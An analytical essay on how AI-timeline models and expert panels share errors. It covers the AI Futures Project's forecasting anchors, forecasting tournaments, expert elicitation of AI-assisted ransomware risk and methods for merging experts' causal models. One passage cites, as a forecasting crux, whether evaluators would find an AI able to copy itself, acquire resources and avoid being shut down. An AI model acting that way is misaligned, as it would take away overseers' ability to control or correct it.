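In the last row, the modellers estimate the input separately and then both use the average. This lowers the input's error variance to 2, and their combined forecast is as accurate as before. The gap is still small, though, and still doesn't show whether the input is right. With common draws, both models are run over the input's whole range, so its uncertainty is visible in the results.

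Modellers rarely start from separate estimates. Many use Epoch AI's measurements of compute growth, so their models may already be partly harmonised.

### Three anchors and one forecaster

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast is a good test of these ideas because its three anchors (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue) gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo was "struck by the fact" that they did so "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result.

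The three methods are different ways to set the same number in one model, the effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder. With time horizons or revenue, the forecaster extends the trend to a level that seems right for an automated coder and reads off the effective compute at that level. With coding uplift, the forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing now, and the model calculates the effective compute. The AI Futures Project then uses the rest of the model to convert that effective compute into a date.

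| | Time horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | METR's test tasks | Staff surveys, a METR study and researchers' estimates | The leading AI company's revenue |
| Main guess | The horizon an automated coder needs | How fast uplift is growing | The revenue that goes with an automated coder |
| Today's coding uplift | Same estimate | Same estimate | Same estimate |
| Projections of compute and staff | Same | Same | Same |
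| Effect of AI on the pace of research | Same equations | Same equations | Same equations |
| Person choosing the numbers | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo |

Today's uplift, in the third row, helps calibrate the model whichever anchor the forecaster chooses, so Kokotajlo's estimate that engineers now work twice as fast affects all three dates.

The evidence in the top row also overlaps a little, since one unusually good AI can raise test scores, staff enthusiasm and sales together. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift was doubling about every two months, but the latest survey followed Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-term trend. The project corrected for this in its uplift estimate, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

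Kokotajlo then chose a five-month doubling time, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In the simple version of the uplift method, this puts the automated coder about six months later than a 3.5-month doubling time would. The revenue method needs a similar judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold annual growth. If an automated coder corresponded to 100 times today's revenue (an invented figure), sixfold growth would put it seven months later than tenfold growth. Each method leaves enough room for judgement that a forecaster who already has a date in mind could unintentionally arrive at it with all three.

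The forecasters raise this problem themselves in a footnote, writing that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before settling on uplift inputs. Kokotajlo reports guessing the inputs before calculating the dates. That helps, but someone who has forecast AI for years probably has a fair idea of which inputs lead to which dates.

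The agreement is evidence against one criticism of the original method, that its date came from an arbitrary time-horizon requirement and a curve that bends upwards. The uplift and revenue methods don't use a time-horizon requirement, and the revenue method treats revenue as an ordinary exponential function of capability. The forecasters expect the growth of uplift to speed up somewhat, but this affects the date much less than it does with time horizons. So if those two choices had badly distorted the original date, the other methods would probably have given different dates. The agreement can't reveal an error in the parts that all three methods share. If the shared parts account for half of the variance in each date's error, the three methods are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. If the shared parts account for three-quarters, they are equivalent to 1.2.

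The August update corrected a shared error. The model's estimate of how observed progress relates to effective compute relied on the assumption that AI was not yet speeding up its own development. As AI began to help noticeably, this assumption made the predicted date for the automated coder too early. If the error affected every anchor, comparing the anchors could not have exposed it.

Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, which compares actual events with the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario begins in April 2025 and has coding automated 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 28 months and ends in mid-2027, and at 60% it ends in early 2028. This method doesn't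 use the model's compute projections, so it is more independent of the anchors than they are of one another. But Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, and the calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant pace.

The fourth method led Kokotajlo to move the forecast only one month earlier, which seems about right for a method that has so much in common with the other three. New evidence soon moved the forecast much further. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's acceleration of research was five months *ahead* of the AI 2027 scenario. The new forecasts may be wrong too, but the rough agreement between four methods had not led the forecasters to expect such a large change within three months.

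### The descent of compute-based models

The AI Futures Model is related to the models that readers are most likely to compare it with. Since the 1980s, forecasters had compared the speed of computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. This method did not produce stable dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 model still used the brain for comparison but estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a comparable system. Later modellers kept some parts of Cotra's approach and replaced others.

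| Model | Inherited | Replaced or added |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | The brain as a yardstick | Training computation in place of running speed; effective compute |
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute; Cotra's way of setting the requirement | Automation task by task; AI that speeds up research |
| GATE, 2025 | Effective compute; a similar requirement; automation task by task | Investment that the model calculates from the economy |
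| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Effective compute; AI that speeds up research | A requirement based on AI's measured performance; research taste |

With its standard inputs, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034. Davidson's model, updated with late-2024 data, gives about 2030, and the AI Futures Model's first forecasts put the automated coder at around the same time or slightly later. The milestones differ, but many readers would still see three models pointing to the early 2030s.

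Agreement between GATE and Davidson's model is weak evidence about the compute requirement, because both base it on the brain. The AI Futures Model bases it on METR's measurements, so its agreement with Davidson's model is better evidence on that point. Replacing an inherited part makes a model more independent than adding a new part beside it, because an inherited part that is kept continues to produce the same error.

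All four models still treat capability as something that rises with a single quantity, effective compute. The AI Futures Project increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute is enough to measure an AI's capability. GATE also leaves out training data, and the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would make the dates somewhat later. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data may well fill the gap, but if it doesn't, both models' dates will be too early for the same reason.

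### Outside tests and competing models

Sarma and colleagues point out that a single team or person usually builds each influential forecasting model, and that nobody outside has systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. They call for independent replication of Cotra's model and similar ones, "red teams" to construct scenarios in which a leading forecast fails, and a public comparison of the models' assumptions. The people who do this work should be independent of the organisations whose future the models predict.

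Replicating a model and building a competing one reveal different mistakes. A team that rebuilds the AI Futures Model from its description might find an error in the code, but would reproduce the assumption that effective compute determines capability. Only a model with a different structure can test that assumption. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who would be less likely to base a model on effective compute.

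Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also expected to need several models of AI risk, partly because different decisions call for different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, while a regulator choosing between safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard interrupts an attack. Jackson and colleagues add that disagreement between models is useful because it shows which structural assumptions matter most.

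They also suggest that modelling groups could share components, such as a standard list of the steps in a cyberattack. This would save work and make models easier to compare, but it could also make their errors more correlated. If the correlation between five models' errors rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the effective-number formula implies that the five would be equivalent to 1.5 independent models instead of 2.8. Sharing definitions and output formats is safer than sharing estimates, since two groups can use the same list of attack steps and still estimate separately how often each step succeeds.

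Adding an unusual model can make a combined forecast less accurate. If an existing model has an error variance of 1 and an independent new model has an error variance of 4, their simple average has a variance of 1.25, worse than the existing model alone. The new model improves the forecast only if it gets less weight than the existing one. Even with no weight, it may still reveal an assumption that all the established models share.

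The COVID-19 hub's combined projection was much better calibrated than a typical team's, which supports keeping several models. But it was still overconfident, as one would expect if the teams shared some errors that averaging could not remove.

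## How mixed expert panels affect agreement

Experts on a panel can share errors, just as models can. Organisers often try to avoid this by recruiting a *mixed panel*, with members from different professions such as economics, AI research and forecasting. Agreement among its members looks more convincing than agreement among close colleagues. How much weight this agreement deserves depends on who joins the panel, what information everyone receives, and whether members discuss the question before giving a final answer.

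### Composition, information and discussion

A simple identity connects a panel's spread with its accuracy. If member i gives the answer x_i, the panel's average is x̄ and the truth is t, then

(x̄ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − t)² − (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

The squared error of a panel's average answer equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. If two panels have equally accurate members, the panel that disagrees more has the more accurate average. Recruiting people who guess wildly increases the variance, but it also raises the members' average error.

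The table uses invented answers to the question of how many years away a milestone is. The truth is 8 years.

| Panel | Answers | Range | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four economists | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| Two AI researchers and two economists | 4, 6, 14, 16 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| The mixed panel after a misleading briefing | 10, 11, 15, 16 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| The mixed panel after an accurate briefing | 6, 7, 11, 12 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
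| The mixed panel after everyone compromises | 7, 8, 12, 13 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Mixing the professions doubles the range and cuts the error from 7 years to 2, because here the two professions err in opposite directions. If the AI researchers had also guessed too late, mixing would have helped much less. The misleading briefing moves everyone halfway towards 16 years, and the accurate one moves them halfway towards 8. In the last row, members move halfway towards their group's average, which makes them look more certain without improving the forecast.

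Four of these panels have a range of six years, yet their errors run from one to seven years. Discussion can change nothing, or it can have any of the effects shown in the last three rows, depending on whether it spreads one member's mistake, spreads one member's knowledge or just makes people compromise.

### A tournament in which hardly anyone changed their mind

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to find out whether superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war could persuade each other about threats to humanity. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Cash prizes rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations.

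| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were updating rationally on evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially on questions that nobody will be able to score for decades.

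An organiser who surveyed only one of these groups would have found a fairly stable view and might have taken it for expert consensus. The mixed panel revealed the disagreement, but discussion did not help settle it.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it ran in April and May 2023 with 11 "AI skeptics" and 11 "AI concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community. Because the organisers chose both groups for their opposing views, the gap between them doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree.

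During the project, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants also looked for *cruxes* (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would be settled by 2030. The best one was whether an organisation such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

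Resolving a crux can do so little to close the gap on average because one answer often widens it about as much as the other narrows it. In an invented example, the concerned group would move from 20% to 15% if the answer were no and to 25% if it were yes, while the skeptics would hardly move on a no and would move to 1% on a yes. A no would therefore narrow the gap by about 5 percentage points, and a yes would widen it by about 4.

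The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years and counted outcomes such as very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the project's most thought-provoking results. Much of the dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon AI could cause such harm, which depends on context assumptions as well as on AI itself.

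### Which group was right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores both groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

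| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' estimate was almost twice the superforecasters'. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

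Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Pooling participants' forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the medians did not beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. Pooling also can't remove an error that both groups make. A panel with equal numbers from each group would have given the four AI outcomes an average probability of about 17%.

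People's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so it gives little reason to trust one side over the other. Epoch AI found a similar result when it scored 421 forecasters in a survey of predictions for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and those with shorter timelines were about as accurate as the rest.

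That survey also shows how shared information can create a shared error. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The questionnaire had given everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on August 2024 data, but revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and 3.4 times the correct figure is about $22 billion. The outdated figure could therefore explain around 40% of the error. Adding more forecasters would not have reduced that part, because they would all have read the same questionnaire.

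### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began regularly surveying 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They recruited leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, aiming for people policymakers would be likely to consult.

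Across all questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. For example, a quarter of the experts thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

In the economists' survey, people's own uncertainty mattered far more than disagreement between them. The contrast with the panel may be due to different questions, but the percentages also depend on how accurately people judge their own uncertainty. If the panel's members stated ranges only half as wide as they should have been, correcting them would quadruple the variance within each person and raise its share from 49% to 79%, without any change in the central forecasts. A large share for disagreement can therefore partly reflect overconfidence.

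Individual experts disagreed widely, but there was little disagreement between professions. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, and only 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. So recruiting from more professions would do little to diversify a panel like this one. An organiser who wants a wide range of views would do better to ask candidates for a preliminary forecast and choose people whose forecasts differ.

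In spring 2026 the panel again answered one of its first questions, which asked them to rate AI's expected impact by 2040. On the rating scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers from both rounds, which were nine months apart.

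| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 over nine months. Seeing the same news about AI seems to have brought the groups closer together, which four months of argument in the tournament had not done, though the tournament's questions about extinction were much further from anything people could observe. Most individuals hardly changed their answers. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

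Superforecasters were no longer always more cautious than the experts. Their median forecast for when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The groups' agreement on a shorter-term question was probably misleading. All three saw the same starting value of 1.5 hours for the longest time horizon at 80% success, and their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, with more than seven months of the year left. One more doubling would take the horizon past six hours, far above every group's median.

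A later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered risk, using the slow and rapid AI progress scenarios from the economists' survey. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, again one in which more than 10% of people die, at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. This forecast depends heavily on the scenario, unlike the forecast for economic growth.

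That suggests the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may have disagreed partly because they imagined different rates of progress. If the experts had rapid progress in mind and the superforecasters slow progress, their risk estimates could have differed severalfold even if they agreed about how dangerous any given AI would be. The adversarial collaboration is some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because its participants had plenty of time to notice such a simple mismatch. But the tournament's organizers could have tested it directly by asking for forecasts under each scenario.

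### Eliciting the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Models of AI risk need numbers for which there is little data, so modellers often ask specialists to estimate them. A group led by SaferAI did this for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's procedure, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

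1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone.
2. The experts compare their estimates and reasons in a facilitated discussion.
3. Each makes a second estimate, again alone.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

For every quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

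The IDEA protocol separates the effects of panel composition and discussion by asking experts for estimates before and after they talk. The spread of the first estimates reflects who is on the panel and what everyone was told, and any change in the second comes mainly from the discussion. IDEA does not require consensus, so experts can hear an argument and keep their own estimates.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine accepted. The organisers gave the experts an estimate of each risk factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each person had to make 50 estimates per round for the full model. Superforecasters ran the discussion.

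The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that quantities vary more partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, no expert can say that AI will make it succeed ten times as often.

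The wide spread still matters because the model multiplies these factors together, so a panel can agree on every step of an attack and still give very different estimates of the total harm. Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at 60% and the number of attackers at 200, while another puts them at 75% and 1,000. The difference in the chance of success changes expected damage by a factor of 1.25, and the difference in the number of attackers changes it by a factor of 5.

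One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers less effective. That expert seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Organisers can't assume that every expert uses the common information they hand out. Asking about any estimate below the baseline would show whether the expert had a reason for it or had missed the figure.

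The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the rest of the panel were less confident. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between distance from the group's average and the width of the stated range. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they were outliers and others barely did. The correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

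### Discussion between modelling teams

Discussion is most useful when people disagree because they have understood the question differently. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Katriona Shea and colleagues describe using discussion to resolve such misunderstandings early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Modelling teams projected what would happen in the same mid-sized US county under several policies for reopening workplaces, discussed their assumptions and results, and then ran their models again. The organisers wanted to clear up ambiguities in the task and share useful data while leaving real scientific disagreements in place.

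The final projections from 17 models still differed greatly in the number of infections, but the models ranked the policies in much the same order. Because the teams had discussed their interpretations, the remaining differences were better evidence of scientific uncertainty than the first-round differences. This was one of the projects that led to the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub.

AI forecasters could hold the same kind of discussion about a scenario. For example, a short conversation could settle when the "rapid progress" in the economists' survey is supposed to arrive. But if a facilitator pressed the panel to resolve a disagreement about how fast firms adopt new technology, the result would lose information about the panelists' differing views.

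### Language models as panel members

Human panels are slow and expensive. Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate that one cyber-risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks for a single problem. A language model can quickly estimate thousands of risk factors, so the SaferAI group tried replacing experts with one for its other eight cyber-risk models.

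Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity specialists, each with a detailed background. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. Since the risk model multiplies three quantities (attackers, attempts per attacker and damage), an estimate 70% too low on each would reduce the total to under 3% of the human figure. For the whole attack, humans sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

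These comparisons measure similarity to nine people, who may themselves be wrong. The simulated experts also varied less than the humans. Murray and colleagues note that this could mean real agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. The second seems more likely to me, because all five personas share training data and nearly the same prompt, so a false belief about ransomware would probably appear in every answer. Five such personas may provide little more information than one independent expert. Showing the personas one another's estimates for a second round made no significant difference, so the organisers dropped that step.

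In earlier tests, the simulated experts closely matched the more conservative of two human groups. A panel made only of simulated experts would therefore reproduce one side of a human disagreement and leave out the other. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants had doubts about the method but wanted it tested, because so few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. They also questioned whether superforecasters could judge how much AI helps with one technical step of an attack.

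The best AI systems are likely level with superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which was not a statistically significant difference. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. Weak bots explain much of that drop, but the result also shows that a large panel of AI forecasters is not necessarily a good one.

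Success on such questions may not carry over to shared scenarios. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge for AI. Tests on past events are also less reliable because a model may have learned the outcome in training. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for finding gaps in a questionnaire, producing arguments for people to examine, and giving rough first estimates that a human panel can correct.

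### What an organiser should record

A published median and range can't show whether panel members reached the same answer separately. The organiser can preserve that information by recording a few things during the work.

| Record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Everyone invited, who accepted and who recommended them | Whether the panel leaned one way from the start |
| Each member's profession, employer and earlier forecasts on the subject | Whether the panel is diverse in its views as well as its job titles |
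| The scenario, the exact question and every figure shown to members | Errors that everyone could have picked up from the same source |
| Each member's estimate and range before any discussion | How much they agreed without influencing one another |
| Each member's final estimate and the reason for any change | Whether new evidence, a cleared-up misunderstanding or deference brought them together |
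| For simulated experts, the model, version, prompts and number of runs | Whether several "experts" are really one |

The exact wording of a survey question still matters when the results are reported. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's early reports presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Someone could answer 23% whether they were certain of that share or very unsure, and either way they would not have given a probability that rapid progress will happen. Readers spotted the problem because they could check the question, and the institute corrected its description.

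It helps to ask panel members why they changed their answers soon after they do so, while they still remember. In the invented example at the start of this section, an accurate briefing and a polite compromise each halved the range of answers. A reader could not distinguish the two from the final answers alone, but could from members' notes, because members would cite a figure after the briefing and mostly cite one another after the compromise.

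Organisers of mixed panels should date every estimate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports political forecasts from AI systems and human experts, with dates for each. One system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July. The experts might have differed from the system because they had up to six weeks more news, or agreed with it because they had seen its forecasts.

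## How experts' models can be combined

An organiser who has kept every expert's estimates may still have to give a decision-maker one answer. Suppose each expert has a model, even if only a short chain of reasoning with a probability at each step. The organiser can average the experts' inputs and run one model, run each expert's model and average the results, or join the models into a larger one. This choice can change the answer a lot, even when every expert gives the same final estimate.

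### Averaging inputs or averaging outputs

Suppose a disaster requires step A and then step B, and two experts estimate the probability of each.

| | Step A | Step B after A | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average the inputs, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Multiply, then average the outputs | – | – | 0.09 |

Both experts think the disaster has a 9% chance, but averaging their inputs first gives 25%. When a model multiplies two inputs,

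average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

where the covariance measures whether experts who give a high figure for one input also give a high figure for the other. Here it is −0.16, because the expert who thinks A likely thinks B unlikely. If one expert had given 0.9 to both steps and the other 0.1 to both, averaging the inputs would still give 0.25, but averaging the outputs would give 0.41. So averaging inputs can make a risk look too high or too low.

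Averaging the outputs implies that B has a probability of 0.18 once A has happened (0.09 divided by 0.5). This is much closer to expert 1's estimate than to expert 2's. If A happens, that is evidence for expert 1, who expected it. Expert 1's view of B should then get nine times the weight of expert 2's.

When each expert's answers depend on each other, it is better to run each expert's model separately and then average the outputs than to average the inputs first. Suppose two experts forecast whether AI will automate coding by 2028, and whether it will automate the rest of AI research within a year of automating coding. Expert 1 might think coding is the easy part, so it will be automated soon but research will take much longer. Expert 2 might think an AI can't fully automate coding without most of a researcher's skills, so coding will take a while and research will follow quickly. Combining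 Expert 1's coding forecast with Expert 2's research forecast implies that coding is both easy and nearly the whole job of AI research, which neither expert believes.

Mixing experts' estimates is defensible when each expert specialises in a different step. If expert 1 has studied A for years and only guessed at B, and expert 2 has done the opposite, the organiser should multiply expert 1's 0.9 for A by expert 2's 0.9 for B to get 0.81. With several specialists on each step, it makes sense to average their estimates for each step and then multiply the averages.

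According to Jackson and colleagues, SaferAI's cyber-risk modellers pool the experts' estimates for each step by fitting a probability distribution to them, then draw from these distributions in a single model. But in the ransomware study, each expert estimated every factor, so the argument from specialisation applies only partly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools for representing dependence between steps, including *copulas*, functions that join separate distributions into one with a chosen pattern of dependence.

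The error grows with the number of factors. If a model multiplies three quantities and one expert's figures are all five times another's, averaging the inputs gives 27 times the lower expert's total, while averaging the outputs gives 63 times that total.

The order also matters in models that don't multiply anything. In an earlier example, two forecasters agreed that a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, but one assumed tenfold annual growth and got four years, while the other assumed 3.2-fold growth and got eight. Averaging their forecasts gives six years, but averaging their growth rates gives 6.6-fold growth and a forecast of 4.9 years. Instead of choosing between these averages, the organiser could report an even chance of four or eight years, since neither forecaster expects five or six.

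### Merging causal models

Averaging inputs only works if the experts' models contain the same quantities. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) gives conditions for combining models that contain different ones. There, a causal model is a set of variables, with an equation that calculates each endogenous variable from its direct causes. As in a Bayesian network, loops are not allowed.

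Two models are *fully compatible* if every variable they share has the same possible values in both and, for each of those variables, one model *dominates* the other. Roughly, the dominating model contains at least as much information about what causes that variable. For example, one expert might say that investment determines the supply of compute. Another might say that investment determines the number of chip factories, which in turn determines the supply of compute. The second expert's model dominates the first's for compute if it meets three conditions.

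1. Once we leave out the variables that only the factory model contains, compute has the same direct causes in both models. Here the only one is investment.
2. No outside influence reaches compute without going through investment. An earthquake that closes factories would break this condition.
3. Any given level of investment leads to the same supply of compute in both models.

The second condition is strict, so Alrajeh and colleagues also allow a weaker version. The analyst chooses a *default setting*, such as "no earthquakes", for any factor that one expert never considered, and requires the models to agree only under that setting.

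When two compatible models are merged, each shared variable takes its equation from the model that dominates, and every other variable keeps its own. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no loops and preserves the conclusions of both originals at the default settings. Analysts can also use it for questions that neither original covers, such as what would happen if a government changed two variables, one found only in the first expert's model and the other only in the second's.

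Bradley, Dietrich and List proved that no rule for merging causal graphs can satisfy a set of requirements that each look reasonable. Alrajeh and colleagues later avoided this result partly by refusing to merge models that conflict and partly by dropping a requirement they consider unreasonable.

In one example, two experts disagree about how political conflict causes famine. One thinks it does so only by reducing crop yields, and the other thinks it causes famine directly and has no effect on yields. Neither model dominates the other, so the analyst has to keep both as candidates.

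When larger models conflict in only one place, an analyst can split each model into parts that follow the order of cause and effect, then merge the parts that agree. Alrajeh and colleagues do this with two accounts of how prisoners in the United States become radicalised. The accounts differ on what determines order in a prison, but their explanations of the boundary between prisoners and radical communities outside are compatible. An intervention on that boundary can therefore draw on both accounts.

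### One variable with different causes

AI researchers and economists often include the same variable in their models but give it different causes. Suppose an engineer and an economist both think a milestone is six years away if algorithms keep improving at today's speed. In the engineer's model, that speed depends on the chips available for experiments, and a shortage would cut it to 60% of today's level. In the economist's model, it depends on the number of researchers, and a hiring freeze would cut it to 70%. Neither model includes the other's cause.

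Alrajeh and colleagues call such models *partially compatible* if they agree whenever the causes that one expert left out are at their default settings. Here the defaults are ample chips and normal hiring, and with both in place, each model gives full-speed progress. In the merged model, the speed of progress depends on both chip supply and hiring.

| Chips | Hiring | Speed of progress | Years to the milestone | Whose model gives this |
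|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Normal | 100% | 6 | Both |
| Short | Normal | 60% | 10 | The engineer's |
| Ample | Frozen | 70% | 8.6 | The economist's |
| Short | Frozen | Undefined | Undefined | Neither |

The merged model leaves the last row undefined because neither expert supplied the information. If the scarcer resource alone determines the speed, the speed is 60% and the milestone takes 10 years. If the two effects multiply, the speed is 42% and the milestone takes about 14 years. If the losses add, it takes 20 years.

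An investment slump could easily cause both a chip shortage and a hiring freeze, so the undefined row may matter most. Averaging the models' outputs would have hidden the problem. In a slump, the engineer's model gives 10 years and the economist's gives 8.6, for an average of 9.3, which is less than the wait from the chip shortage alone.

The default settings are context assumptions that the experts may never have written down. If the economist had assumed a chip shortage, the economist's "full speed" would describe a world where the engineer expects 60%, and the two models would conflict. The analyst should ask each expert what they assumed about the other's variable, and ask about the missing row in the same conversation.

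### Probabilities for rival models

If some of the experts' models conflict, Alrajeh and colleagues give each possible merged model a probability based on how much the decision-maker trusts each expert. To the famine example they add a third expert, who agrees that conflict causes famine directly and also thinks that government corruption causes conflict. This expert's model is compatible with the direct-effect expert's but not with the crop-yield expert's. The decision-maker's confidence is 0.4 in the crop-yield expert, 0.6 in the direct-effect expert and 0.5 in the corruption expert.

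For each group of compatible experts, the analyst calculates the chance that those experts are right and all the others are wrong, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Who is right | Calculation | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Crop-yield expert only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Direct-effect expert only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Corruption expert only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
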